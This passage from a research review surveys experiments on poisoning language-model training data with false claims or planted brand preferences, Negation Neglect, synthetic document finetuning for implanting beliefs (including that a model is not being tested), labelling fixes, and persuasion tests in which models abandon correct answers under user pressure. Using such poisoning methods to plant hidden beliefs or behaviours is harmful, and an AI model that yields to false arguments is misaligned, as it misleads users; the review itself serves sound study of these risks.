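"Survived post-training" also means only that Zhang and colleagues could still measure an effect afterwards. They didn't measure the effect before post-training, so they couldn't tell how much it had shrunk. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured it at both stages in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three of the product comparisons. At a dose of 0.1%, base models favoured the planted brand 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models of the same size. After instruction tuning, in which models learn from example answers, the difference was 0.9 to 7.4 points. The two largest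 models kept less than 15% of the effect.

The format of the added text also mattered. In both studies, most of it looked like a chat, with user and assistant labels. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, making the text more like an ordinary web page, the effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model disappeared after tuning. With 20 held-out items for each of three brand pairs, shifts of two or three points are hard to tell from noise. Still, the results suggest that post-training can remove most of a planted preference.

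### Share of the corpus or number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 documents meant to plant a behaviour had a similar effect across these model and corpus sizes. Larger corpora therefore did not dilute the effect, as they would if it depended on the documents' share of the corpus.

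Graf and colleagues' figures for base models fit this pattern. The team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage of added text meant many more added tokens for a larger model.

| Base model | Share of corpus | Added tokens (approximate) | Shift towards planted brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
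| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The two models shifted by roughly the same amount after training on roughly the same number of added tokens, although the tokens' share of the training data differed tenfold. The models also differ in size, so this comparison can't cleanly separate the effect of the number of added tokens from the effect of their share.

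The corpus contains text that contradicts most false claims, but little that contradicts a hidden behaviour or a preference between car brands. For a disputed fact, a larger corpus usually contains more rebuttals as well as more endorsements, so the number of false documents could matter less than the ratio of endorsements to rebuttals.

### How many answers change in continued pretraining

Churina and colleagues directly varied the balance between true and false text. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts. Training lasted about 12,000 steps of 1,024 tokens each, or about 12 million tokens.

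When 10% of the added text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. At 90% and 100%, they gave it more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. According to the paper's abstract, doses of "50–100%" flip over 55% of responses, but the detailed results support this only for the 90% and 100% doses.

The low-dose result looks a lot like frequency matching. At a dose of 10% false text, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 64% true answers, 8% false answers and 28% that matched neither. Excluding those that matched neither, 11% of the answers were false, which is close to the share of false text.

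The model's preferences stayed stable for long stretches and then flipped within a short period of training. When all the added text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. The false facts carried over only partly to Russian, where questions produced fewer clear false answers and more ambiguous ones.

Early in training, the models also produced justifications for their new answers. In one output, the justification for 5 × 6 being 25 was that adding 5 to itself six times gives 25. Later the models still gave the false answers, but their explanations turned into repetition or forum chatter. One response gave Marseille as the capital of France, then continued with a request for tips on neighbourhoods to stay in. This suggests that 12,000 steps on such narrow text damaged more than the models' knowledge of the 52 facts.

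At least at 3 billion parameters, most of the large fall in scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, seems to come from the extra training, although the paper attributes it to false text. The models trained on false text averaged 0.12 to 0.16 below the starting score of 0.529. The control, the same model with only true added text, ended 0.15 to 0.17 below it.

Tian and Rizoiu found the same with a different model. After training on false capitals, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.39 points lower than before on MMLU, a broad exam of 14,042 questions. But it scored only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on the true capitals, well within the margin of error. Without that second copy, the researchers could easily have mistaken ordinary forgetting for harm from misinformation.

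### Where the false answer appears inside the model

To locate the change, Churina and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answer outscored the true one mainly from layer 25 onwards. At the last layer, the true answer's score minus the false answer's averaged −7.3 with entirely false text, −4.5 with 90% false text and −1.5 with 50%. With 10%, the average was positive.

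Copying the clean model's internal state into the corrupted one at a single layer restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked best at layers near the end of the network, and less well when the corrupted model favoured the falsehood more strongly.

They take the late change as a sign that the earlier layers still hold the correct knowledge. That may be right, but the method tends to find late changes whether or not it is. Early layers usually don't contain a clear answer yet, so there is little to read from them. The clean model's state at one of the last layers already contains most of its answer, so copying that state into the other model is nearly the same as copying the answer. Copying states is also not a practical repair, because it requires running a clean model on the same question.

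### From false answers to decisions

A model that repeats a false fact may not use it in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements for each target country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models trained on the same number of true statements. In the small Qwen runs, the false statements made up about 35% of training tokens, and another 465 sentences per country named the true capital.

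In the game, a fixed program tries to pick a country's capital from eight city cards using only the model's answers. It asks the model seven questions, each about whether the capital is in a particular set of four cards, and then picks the card that best fits the answers. The questions overlap enough that one wrong answer cannot change the result. The table covers four of the eight models.

| Model | False answer when asked directly | False card picked, true training | False card picked, false training | Loss of accuracy compared with true training |
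|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 22.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 26.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 3.3 points |

Across all eight models, the false capital beat the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the controls.

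The program's error correction explains part of this gap, because several wrong answers must point to the same card. But the gap also appeared in single answers. On one question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for its controls. Another likely reason is that the direct test closely resembles the training sentences. A model can learn to complete "The capital of France is" with "Berlin" without applying this anywhere else.

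If a belief has to hold across different uses, most of these models had not fully adopted the false one, but their belief in the true one had weakened. Gemma lost 26 points of accuracy, far more than its extra choices of the false capital explain, because a mixture of true and false answers often led it to name a third city.

A correct direct answer can also be misleading. At a lower dose of 500 statements, the smallest Qwen model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but only by a very thin margin. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one.

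Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the added tokens.

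The model then claimed in 15 of 36 answers that police had made arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that referred to "arson arrests" but gave the correct number, 24, led to the false claim in 58% of answers, while passages that gave the number 183 but used accurate legal wording never led to it.

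A fact-checker who searched the answers for "183" would therefore miss about half of the false ones. The percentages are rough because the experiment covers only one story and three training runs per condition, and the number of false claims ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 between runs.

### Repairing the damage with true text

Tian and Rizoiu found that further training a Qwen model on true statements corrected its direct answers, but the effect on decisions depended on how the false text had entered the corpus. In one version, false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the model favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the right card in only 10.8% of games. Picking at random would succeed in 12.5%, and control models that went through the same correction reached 88.4%.

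The program picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so there is little evidence that the corrected models still held the false belief. They answered "true" to about half of the questions whatever the right answer was, and seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question about these countries.

In the other version, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, which is much closer to a real web corpus. Game accuracy fell slightly, from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after it. The striking failure of correction therefore occurred in a situation that fringe text rarely creates.

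### Junk text and false text

Low-quality text can harm a model without being false. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four models on posts from Twitter (now X). Their first definition of junk was posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. Length and popularity don't measure truth, since posts in either group can be accurate or false.

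As the junk share rose from 0% to 100%, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 72.1% to 57.2% on a science test with step-by-step reasoning, and from 89.7 to 71 on tasks with long documents. In most of its failures on the science test, the model answered without reasoning first. Training on short posts may have led the model to write short answers, although selecting posts by popularity alone also lowered the score, by 16.6 points. Ten times as much instruction tuning helped but left the reasoning score about 17 points below the original model's.

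The second definition of junk is closer to fringe text. A language model labelled posts as junk if they had superficial topics, such as conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, or an attention-seeking style. The reasoning score was 67.7% after training on only junk, 76.6% with no junk and 77.6% with 80% junk, so replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts was enough to prevent the loss.

Even this definition mixes conspiracy theories with clickbait, and the tests did not cover the conspiracy theories. Xing and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about reasoning habits and cannot show whether a model came to accept false claims.

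### How far the results apply to ordinary fringe text

| Study | Models | Training stage | Dose | Main result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | Trained on 100 billion tokens | From scratch | 0.001% of tokens | 4.8% more harmful content | No false text |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | From scratch, then post-training | 0.1% of tokens | Planted answers favoured more often after post-training | No added dialogues, same post-training |
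| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | From scratch, then instruction tuning | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Brand preference up 3.0 to 20.7 points before tuning, 0.9 to 7.4 after | Clean models of the same size |
| Churina and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion | Continued pretraining | 10% to 100% of added text | False answers rise from 5–9% to over 55% | Continued pretraining on true text |
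| Tian and Rizoiu | 0.5 to 48 billion | Continued pretraining | 1,000 false statements per fact | 95.8–100% false directly, 1.7 to 14.4 points more false decisions | Same number of true statements |
| Xing and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 billion | Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning | 0% to 100% junk, truth not measured | Reasoning score falls from 72.1% to 57.2% | Long posts without reactions |

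The smallest dose in the table, Alber and colleagues' 2,000 articles in 100 billion tokens, is realistic for a notorious claim. At that rate, the 3 trillion tokens of Dolma would contain 60,000 such articles, and Jia and colleagues estimated that 46,000 Dolma documents support a link between vaccines and autism. The dose is far too high for less famous claims. The 330 Dolma documents that recommend magnets for arthritis amount to about 11 per 100 billion tokens.

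Fringe text is also much more varied than the text in these experiments, which repeated a few dozen claims in similar wording. When the same amount of text covers thousands of claims, the model sees each one less often, and Krestnikov's work on mathematics suggests that unrelated errors have less influence than one consistent falsehood. But real conspiracy theories come with supporting arguments and related claims, which a lone sentence about Berlin lacks. Experiments with isolated facts could therefore underestimate how much a full conspiracy theory influences a model.

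Other pages usually contradict a fringe claim, too. The supporting ratio of 31% for vaccines and autism falls between Churina and colleagues' doses of 10% and 50%, far from the doses that flipped most answers. Many pages also mention a false claim only to label it false, and researchers have tested the effect of such text in separate experiments. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones, even though fewer pages back up obscure facts. Their sample of 52 facts is too small to settle whether common facts are easier to overwrite.

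Timing is the hardest difference to judge. Adding the false text at the end of training probably exaggerates its effect, as in the Llama 2 experiment with Chinese state media. But later text may not remove falsehoods learned early in training. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, false capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165 answers after 2,048 further training steps without the target countries. In the bushfire experiment, the number 183 fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3, but most replies still gave a number that was far too high.

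Experiments that train models from scratch are the better guide to ordinary pretraining, because in both the false text is a tiny part of a varied corpus. The false text had real but limited effects in these experiments, and in Graf and colleagues' models the effects mostly disappeared after tuning. The large flips in continued pretraining are more relevant to a developer who updates a finished model with a narrow set of recent documents without checking them.

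### Calibration

These results cover accuracy, preferences and harmful content, not calibration. Some of the studies compare the probabilities of a true and a false answer, but only to see which is higher.

A rough estimate from Tian and Rizoiu's figures puts their smallest model's calibration error at about 0.1 at a dose of 500. The model favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, by an average of 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, and the false capital in the other 18, by an average of 0.30. If every case had its group's average margin, the model's confidence in its preferred answer would be 1/(1 + e^−0.15), or 54%, in the first group and 57% in the second. Its confidence would then average 56%, although it was right in only 45% of cases. After training on true statements, its confidence in the true capital was close to 100%.

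So at this dose the model lost most of its accuracy but also most of its confidence, and remained fairly well calibrated on this narrow choice between two answers. It would be poorly calibrated at higher doses. At a dose of 1,000, the same model favoured the false capital every time. With only two answers, its confidence in the one it favours must be at least 50%, so its calibration error would be at least 0.5.

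## Experiments that label false text as false

The experiments described so far added false claims to the training data without labeling them as false. A model trained on a page that labels a claim as false could learn the claim, the label or both.

### Documents with warnings around a false story

In experiments from May 2026, models trained on false claims that were labelled as false mostly learned the claims anyway, an effect the researchers named Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treat it as true. They then added several sentences to the start and end of every document, warning that the story was entirely made up and nobody should believe it. They continued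 pretraining Qwen3.5-397B, a large open chat model, on these documents, using a separate copy of the model for each claim.

To measure belief, the researchers asked each copy of the model 50 questions of four kinds, some of which tested whether it was only repeating the claim. The original model's answers agreed with the claims 2.5% of the time. This rose to 88.6% after training on the documents with warnings and to 92.4% after training on the same documents without them, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

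Reminders that a claim was false made little difference, even when they came before and after every sentence that mentioned it. Labelling the claims as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, didn't work either, and a smaller Qwen model's belief in them rose from 12% to over 97%. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 also showed Negation Neglect. Six claims is a small sample, but an effect this large and consistent is unlikely to come from the choice of questions.

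### Why the same warning works in a prompt

The original model could process the warnings correctly. When the researchers put the documents in its prompt instead of training on them, only 15.3% of its answers agreed with the claims. In a prompt, the warning and the claim are both available when the model computes its answer, whereas after training only the changes to the model's parameters remain.

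Those changes depend on the training loss. Let W be the warning and C the sentence "Ed Sheeran won the gold medal". Training on the document lowers

−log p(C | W),

which is the loss on the claim given the warning before it. A later question from a user contains no warning, so the answer depends on p(C | question), which this loss doesn't include. Training can lower the loss by making C more probable only after such warnings, or by making it more probable everywhere.

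The researchers checked that a model can learn to predict the documents while rejecting their claim. They trained a smaller Qwen model on documents claiming that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, together with answers to 150 questions that pushed it towards denying the eruption. The model learned to deny it, and its loss on new documents with warnings fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same loss as training without the extra answers. But when the researchers removed those answers and kept training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. They conclude that training is biased towards representing the claim as true, but leave open why. An association that applies everywhere may be easier to store than one that applies only after a warning.

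In a short further experiment, a paragraph describing the claim came before each document but didn't count toward the loss. The model didn't adopt the claim at all, even though it still trained on the whole document. The paragraph probably made the claim predictable, so storing the claim in the parameters would have done little to reduce the loss.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a similar set-up to try to make a model believe whatever fact a user places in a special tag. They put each false fact in the tag before documents about it and computed no loss on the tag. At the lowest of three learning rates, which set the size of each parameter change, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model believed the facts only when the tag was present. At the two higher rates, it also believed them without the tag. Negation Neglect might therefore be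 weaker with smaller parameter changes, although a tag that states the fact is a much more direct cue than a warning.

### Corrections and denials inside the sentence

Adding corrections to the documents reduced belief in the false claims more than adding a warning did. When the documents also explained that Noah Lyles had won the race, and gave similar corrections for the other claims, average belief was 39.9%, and it was highest for the more plausible claims.

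Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim worked best. The researchers generated new documents that described two of the claims as myths, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief was 0% for the Sheeran claim and 7% for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is a dentist. The model denied the Holloway claim when asked open questions but still wrote "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence, because training on many sentences saying he is not a dentist had linked his name to dentistry. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the loss, belief fell to 1.6%.

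Denials inside the sentence probably work because the model learns to predict the "not" as part of the text about Sheeran. In *How language models process negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters handle negation mainly by building a representation of the whole negative phrase. For example, "not gas" becomes a representation that favours liquids and solids. A warning several sentences away would not be part of such a phrase. However, the study didn't test what models learn from negation in training.

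Base models may have more trouble even with a plain "not". *Represented but misread* (2026) tested statements about which country a city is in, and the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated one. A probe trained to separate true from false simple statements classified the negated ones backwards, because it tracked only whether the city and country belong together. Post-training corrected the models' answers. The models in the Negation Neglect experiments had already been post-trained, so their success with "did not win" may not carry over to a model still in pretraining.

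An informal follow-up, published on a forum, tried more natural warnings. Attributing the story to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert call it false, reduced belief significantly more than flatly stating that the document was false. This would make sense if models respond best to kinds of framing that are common on the web. But the experiment tested only one claim, and its author later attributed the result largely to differences in phrasing, since any mention of athletics or medals in the warning seemed to help. The model may have learned to reject that one claim rather than to heed warnings.

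### How deeply models hold implanted facts

The documents in these experiments came from synthetic document finetuning, a method safety researchers use to give a model a chosen belief, such as that it is not being tested, and then observe its behaviour. To make the documents, a language model first describes in detail a world in which the claim is true. It then plans many types of document from that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and writes and revises them. The researchers then continue pretraining a finished chat model on these documents.

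In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how closely beliefs implanted this way resemble ordinary knowledge. They used 24 false facts, usually implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, with 40,000 documents per fact and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible news events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The researchers looked for three signs of a deep belief: the model applies it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true statement.

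Most of the implanted facts passed the first two tests. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Telling models that they had just been trained on something false lowered belief only slightly, and longer reasoning had little effect. Belief in obvious falsehoods was less robust. The model trained on the gravity claim used it in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

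The third test gave a more mixed result. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. Stricter probes, trained to find any difference between the falsehoods and true statements, still picked out most of the falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones, which were about recent events. The difference they detected could reflect disbelief or quirks of the synthetic documents.

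These beliefs were much deeper than those in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, where models repeated a false capital but seldom used it in a game. One likely reason is that the documents were more varied. When Slocum and colleagues changed the variety of the text but not the amount, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the change greatly affected whether models used the fact elsewhere. A conspiracy theory retold in different ways on thousands of pages could therefore influence a model more than one sentence repeated thousands of times.

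Belief typically emerged with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. However, these documents made up a large part of the training text, far more than they would in ordinary pretraining.

Implanting one falsehood may also weaken a model's distinction between true and false in general. A forum study trained Llama 3 models on three obvious falsehoods and used a probe to score unrelated statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two control corpora left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so the change in subject or style may explain some of the drop. These figures are rough because the test used only 40 statements. Using a different test, Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained on one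 false fact became worse at telling real places and companies from invented ones.

### Training on pairs of claims and corrections

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose adding labelled falsehoods to training data. They call this model immunization, by analogy with vaccines that contain weakened germs. They fine-tuned four chat models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 30,609 accurate question-and-answer pairs mixed with 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had judged false, each with a label and a correction. The false claims made up 5% of the examples.

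Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. Raising the share of labeled false text in the training data from 5% to 10% improved one model's rejection rate from 79.0% to 83.5%. Doubling the share again, to 20%, added only 1.5 points and lowered the model's score on a broad exam by nearly two points.

These experiments and those in Negation Neglect train models to do different things, so their results need not conflict, even though only one set finds that labels on false text work.

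| | Negation Neglect | Model immunization |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Long documents telling a false story, with warnings | Short false claims, each with a correction |
| What training rewards | Predicting the document, including the claim | Rejecting or correcting the claim |
| Training stage | Continued pretraining of a chat model | Post-training of a chat model |
| Claims | Six inventions | 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had rejected |
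| Outcome | Whether the model adopts the claim it trained on | Whether it rejects new false claims, and TruthfulQA accuracy |

Immunization teaches a model how to respond when someone presents a claim. It resembles the extra answers in the Vesuvius experiment, which kept the model denying an eruption while it trained on documents describing one, so the two results are compatible. The Vesuvius experiment also suggests a weakness in immunization, because the denial didn't last when training on the documents continued without the extra answers. A developer who immunizes a model and later trains it on unfiltered web text might lose the benefit.

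Raza and colleagues' tests give only limited evidence that the models' judgement improved. A model that rejected every claim would score 100% on a test made up only of false claims, and TruthfulQA also tends to reward disagreement. They acknowledge that models may become too ready to reject claims, but leave this risk to future work. Testing the models on true claims in the same style would show whether they had learned to recognise falsehoods or only to disagree.

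Some of the training's benefit probably carries over to other topics. After training only on health claims, the tested model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Untrained models rejected 41.5% to 51.0% of the mixed claims in the main test. However, a general tendency to reject claims would also produce this pattern.

### Labelling the source instead of the claim

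Developers could also label where a document comes from, without judging each claim in it. This would help if models learned less from sources that had proved unreliable.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a weak version of this effect. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

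The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. It later answered questions about these aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned the difference from the first stage.

The effect was small, the data were artificial, and the researchers can't explain one result that goes against the others. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. In another version, the reliable tag marked correct definitions for 95% of aliases and the unreliable one for 5%, and the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. If the same happened with web sources, a model could learn an occasional falsehood from a usually accurate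 newspaper.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage of training, and even this short negation had only a partial effect. Questions asking for names showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements, but questions about attributes, such as the country where a person lived, did not.

Slocum and colleagues revised their synthetic documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model's belief in the false facts hardly changed. The training text contained no evidence that any of these sources had been wrong before, whereas the text in the alias experiment contained such evidence for every tag. A model may need many examples of a source's errors before the source's label has any effect.

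Web addresses are the most practical source labels because crawled pages already come with them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with addresses matched the average score of a standard model trained on 50% more data. The researchers left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

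On a test of common sense, this model scored 54.7% with no web address in the prompt, 53.6% with the address of the anonymous forum 4chan and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. This shows that the model associated addresses with different kinds of text, but not that it learned fewer false claims from 4chan pages. Users' questions also normally come without an address.

Addresses may help more by indicating a page's topic than by indicating its reliability. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that full addresses, which often contain words from a page's title, helped more than domain names alone. However, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that addresses sped up pretraining while topic labels and scores for educational quality did not. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to add a credibility score to each page, although credibility differs from educational quality.

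Labels can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt. With longer prompts, the two did about equally well. Many questions to chatbots are short, so a model that relied on web addresses during training might be worse at judging what kind of source a question resembles.

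Source labels might still help by protecting useful knowledge from junk. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found in a controlled experiment that a model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when there were seven tokens of junk for every useful one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that adding a fixed string to the start of useful documents improved a model's answers about them. Documents counted as useful if their subjects came up often, regardless of whether they were accurate.

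### Debunking articles that repeat the claim

Fact-checking articles often quote a false claim in full and give the verdict in a separate sentence or label. In the Negation Neglect experiments, models learned false claims when the text was laid out this way. The supporting ratio counts such an article as opposing the claim, but its effect on a model could be closer to that of an article supporting it. Developers who rewrite harmful pages to add context could have the same problem if the context is only a warning at the top.

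Most real debunking articles should do less damage than the experimental documents. They usually explain what is true, which more than halved models' belief in the false claims in the experiments. Many also deny a claim in the same sentence that states it, as do some other pages. One of the researchers recalled an unpublished test in which half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it in this way. Final belief in the more outlandish claims was close to zero.

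Nobody has yet shown Negation Neglect in ordinary pretraining, where documents about one claim are scattered among trillions of other tokens. Models correctly describe Harry Potter as fictional, which would be surprising if they treated every story in their training data as true, though many pages also discuss the books as books. The researchers looked for a natural example in retracted scientific papers, whose text often stays online under a short retraction notice. In some early tests, models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper itself. However, the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction, so the models may have learned the conclusions from text that carried no notice.

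If writers want models to learn the refutation, the evidence favours "vaccines do not cause autism" over "Claim: vaccines cause autism. Verdict: false". Stating what the evidence does show should also help, since a correction worked better than a warning alone. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same fact-checks, one with separate verdicts and the other with the denials written into the sentences.

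## Tests of whether models yield to persuasion and unreliable sources

A model can answer a plain question correctly, then change its answer when a user argues against it or a document in the prompt contradicts it. Researchers test for this by changing only the prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, so a changed answer doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

### Two rates of changing an answer

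Two rates measure a model's susceptibility to persuasion. The misled rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons after a false argument. The corrected rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after a true argument. A good model has a low misled rate and a high corrected rate.

Suppose three models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. A tester then argues against every answer, using false arguments against the 80 correct ones and true arguments against the 20 wrong ones.

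| Model | Correct answers lost | Misled rate | Wrong answers fixed | Corrected rate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 80 | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0% | 80 |
| Always agrees | 80 of 80 | 100% | 20 of 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Usually judges the argument well | 16 of 80 | 20% | 14 of 20 | 70% | 78 |

The stubborn model and the agreeable model each respond the same way to true and false arguments. Only the last model responds differently, with a gap of 50 percentage points. But a test made up entirely of false arguments would rank the stubborn model first. The stubborn model also has a slightly higher final score, because a model that is usually right has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If the models had started with 50 correct answers, the last one would finish with 75 and the stubborn one with 50. The corrected rate therefore matters most on topics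 where models are often wrong, which probably include data voids.

### Arguing with a model

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, ran an early test of persuasion over several turns. They collected 1,500 factual questions that GPT-4 could answer and had it write false arguments about them. Each conversation opened with an unsupported false statement. Up to three more messages repeated the statement or supported it with seemingly logical reasoning, claims of expertise or emotional appeals.

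After each message, the researchers asked the original question again and left this check out of the conversation history. This let them distinguish a changed answer from polite agreement. In roughly a quarter to nearly half of its conversations, ChatGPT went along with the user at some point but still gave the right answer when checked.

By the fourth message, GPT-4 had abandoned 20.7% of its correct answers, ChatGPT 50.1%, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 78.2%. The pseudo-logical arguments were the most effective in 15 of 20 comparisons, and claims of expertise were in the other five.

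Llama 2 was also more likely to abandon answers to which it had initially given a lower probability. Among the answers it kept, its confidence generally fell after one false message. After four messages, it had fallen further on some questions and risen on others. False arguments can therefore affect a model's calibration even when its answers stay correct.

This test measures only the misled rate, because every conversation starts from a correct answer. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) reuses its questions, pairing them with arguments that each contain an assigned logical fallacy. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested both misleading and corrective arguments. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o scored only 27.32% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. If it had started at 70%, for example, it would have lost at least 61% of its correct answers.

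Newer models resist persuasion longer than older ones. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model can't really know anything it learned from text, but offered no evidence about the facts.

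The October models typically gave way within three to eight turns. Some of the February models resisted the emotional appeals that had worked before, but every model eventually gave way to some sequence of arguments. Philosophical arguments worked best on the newer models. A model would first concede that its confidence only reflected its training data, then apply that reasoning to the fact in question.

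These results are good evidence that persistent users can get models to fail, but they don't show how often current models fail and are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The researchers ran each 20-turn conversation five times and counted a turn as a failure if the model failed at that turn in any run. That gives a model 100 chances to fail on each fact. A model that failed independently on just 1% of turns would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once. Openly suspending judgement also counted as a failure, even if the model never endorsed the false claim.

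Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, found that current methods for making models more robust have limits that vary substantially from model to model.

### Whether well-connected facts resist pressure

A model's correct answer may be harder to change if the model also answers related questions correctly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested this with 2,000 facts, each with about eight related facts, or "neighbours". For a question about which mathematician held a certain office, the neighbours would cover the rest of that person's career.

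In a pilot experiment, adding misleading text to the prompt reduced a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 100% to 33.8% on 995 questions that it had previously answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Answering a question consistently was therefore a poor sign that the model would keep its answer under pressure.

They then gave each fact a score that includes its neighbours:

score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

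Here p(target) is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same figures for the m neighbours. A single neighbour that the model usually gets wrong lowers the score a lot. If the model always gets the main question right and its figures for four neighbours are 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.09^(1/4), or 0.55.

The researchers compared the 35% of facts with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest, again using only facts the model had gotten right every time. They pressured the model with messages presented as coming from other AI agents, which either gave a wrong answer or discussed a similar person or thing.

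| Model | Loss of accuracy, well-connected facts | Loss of accuracy, poorly connected facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
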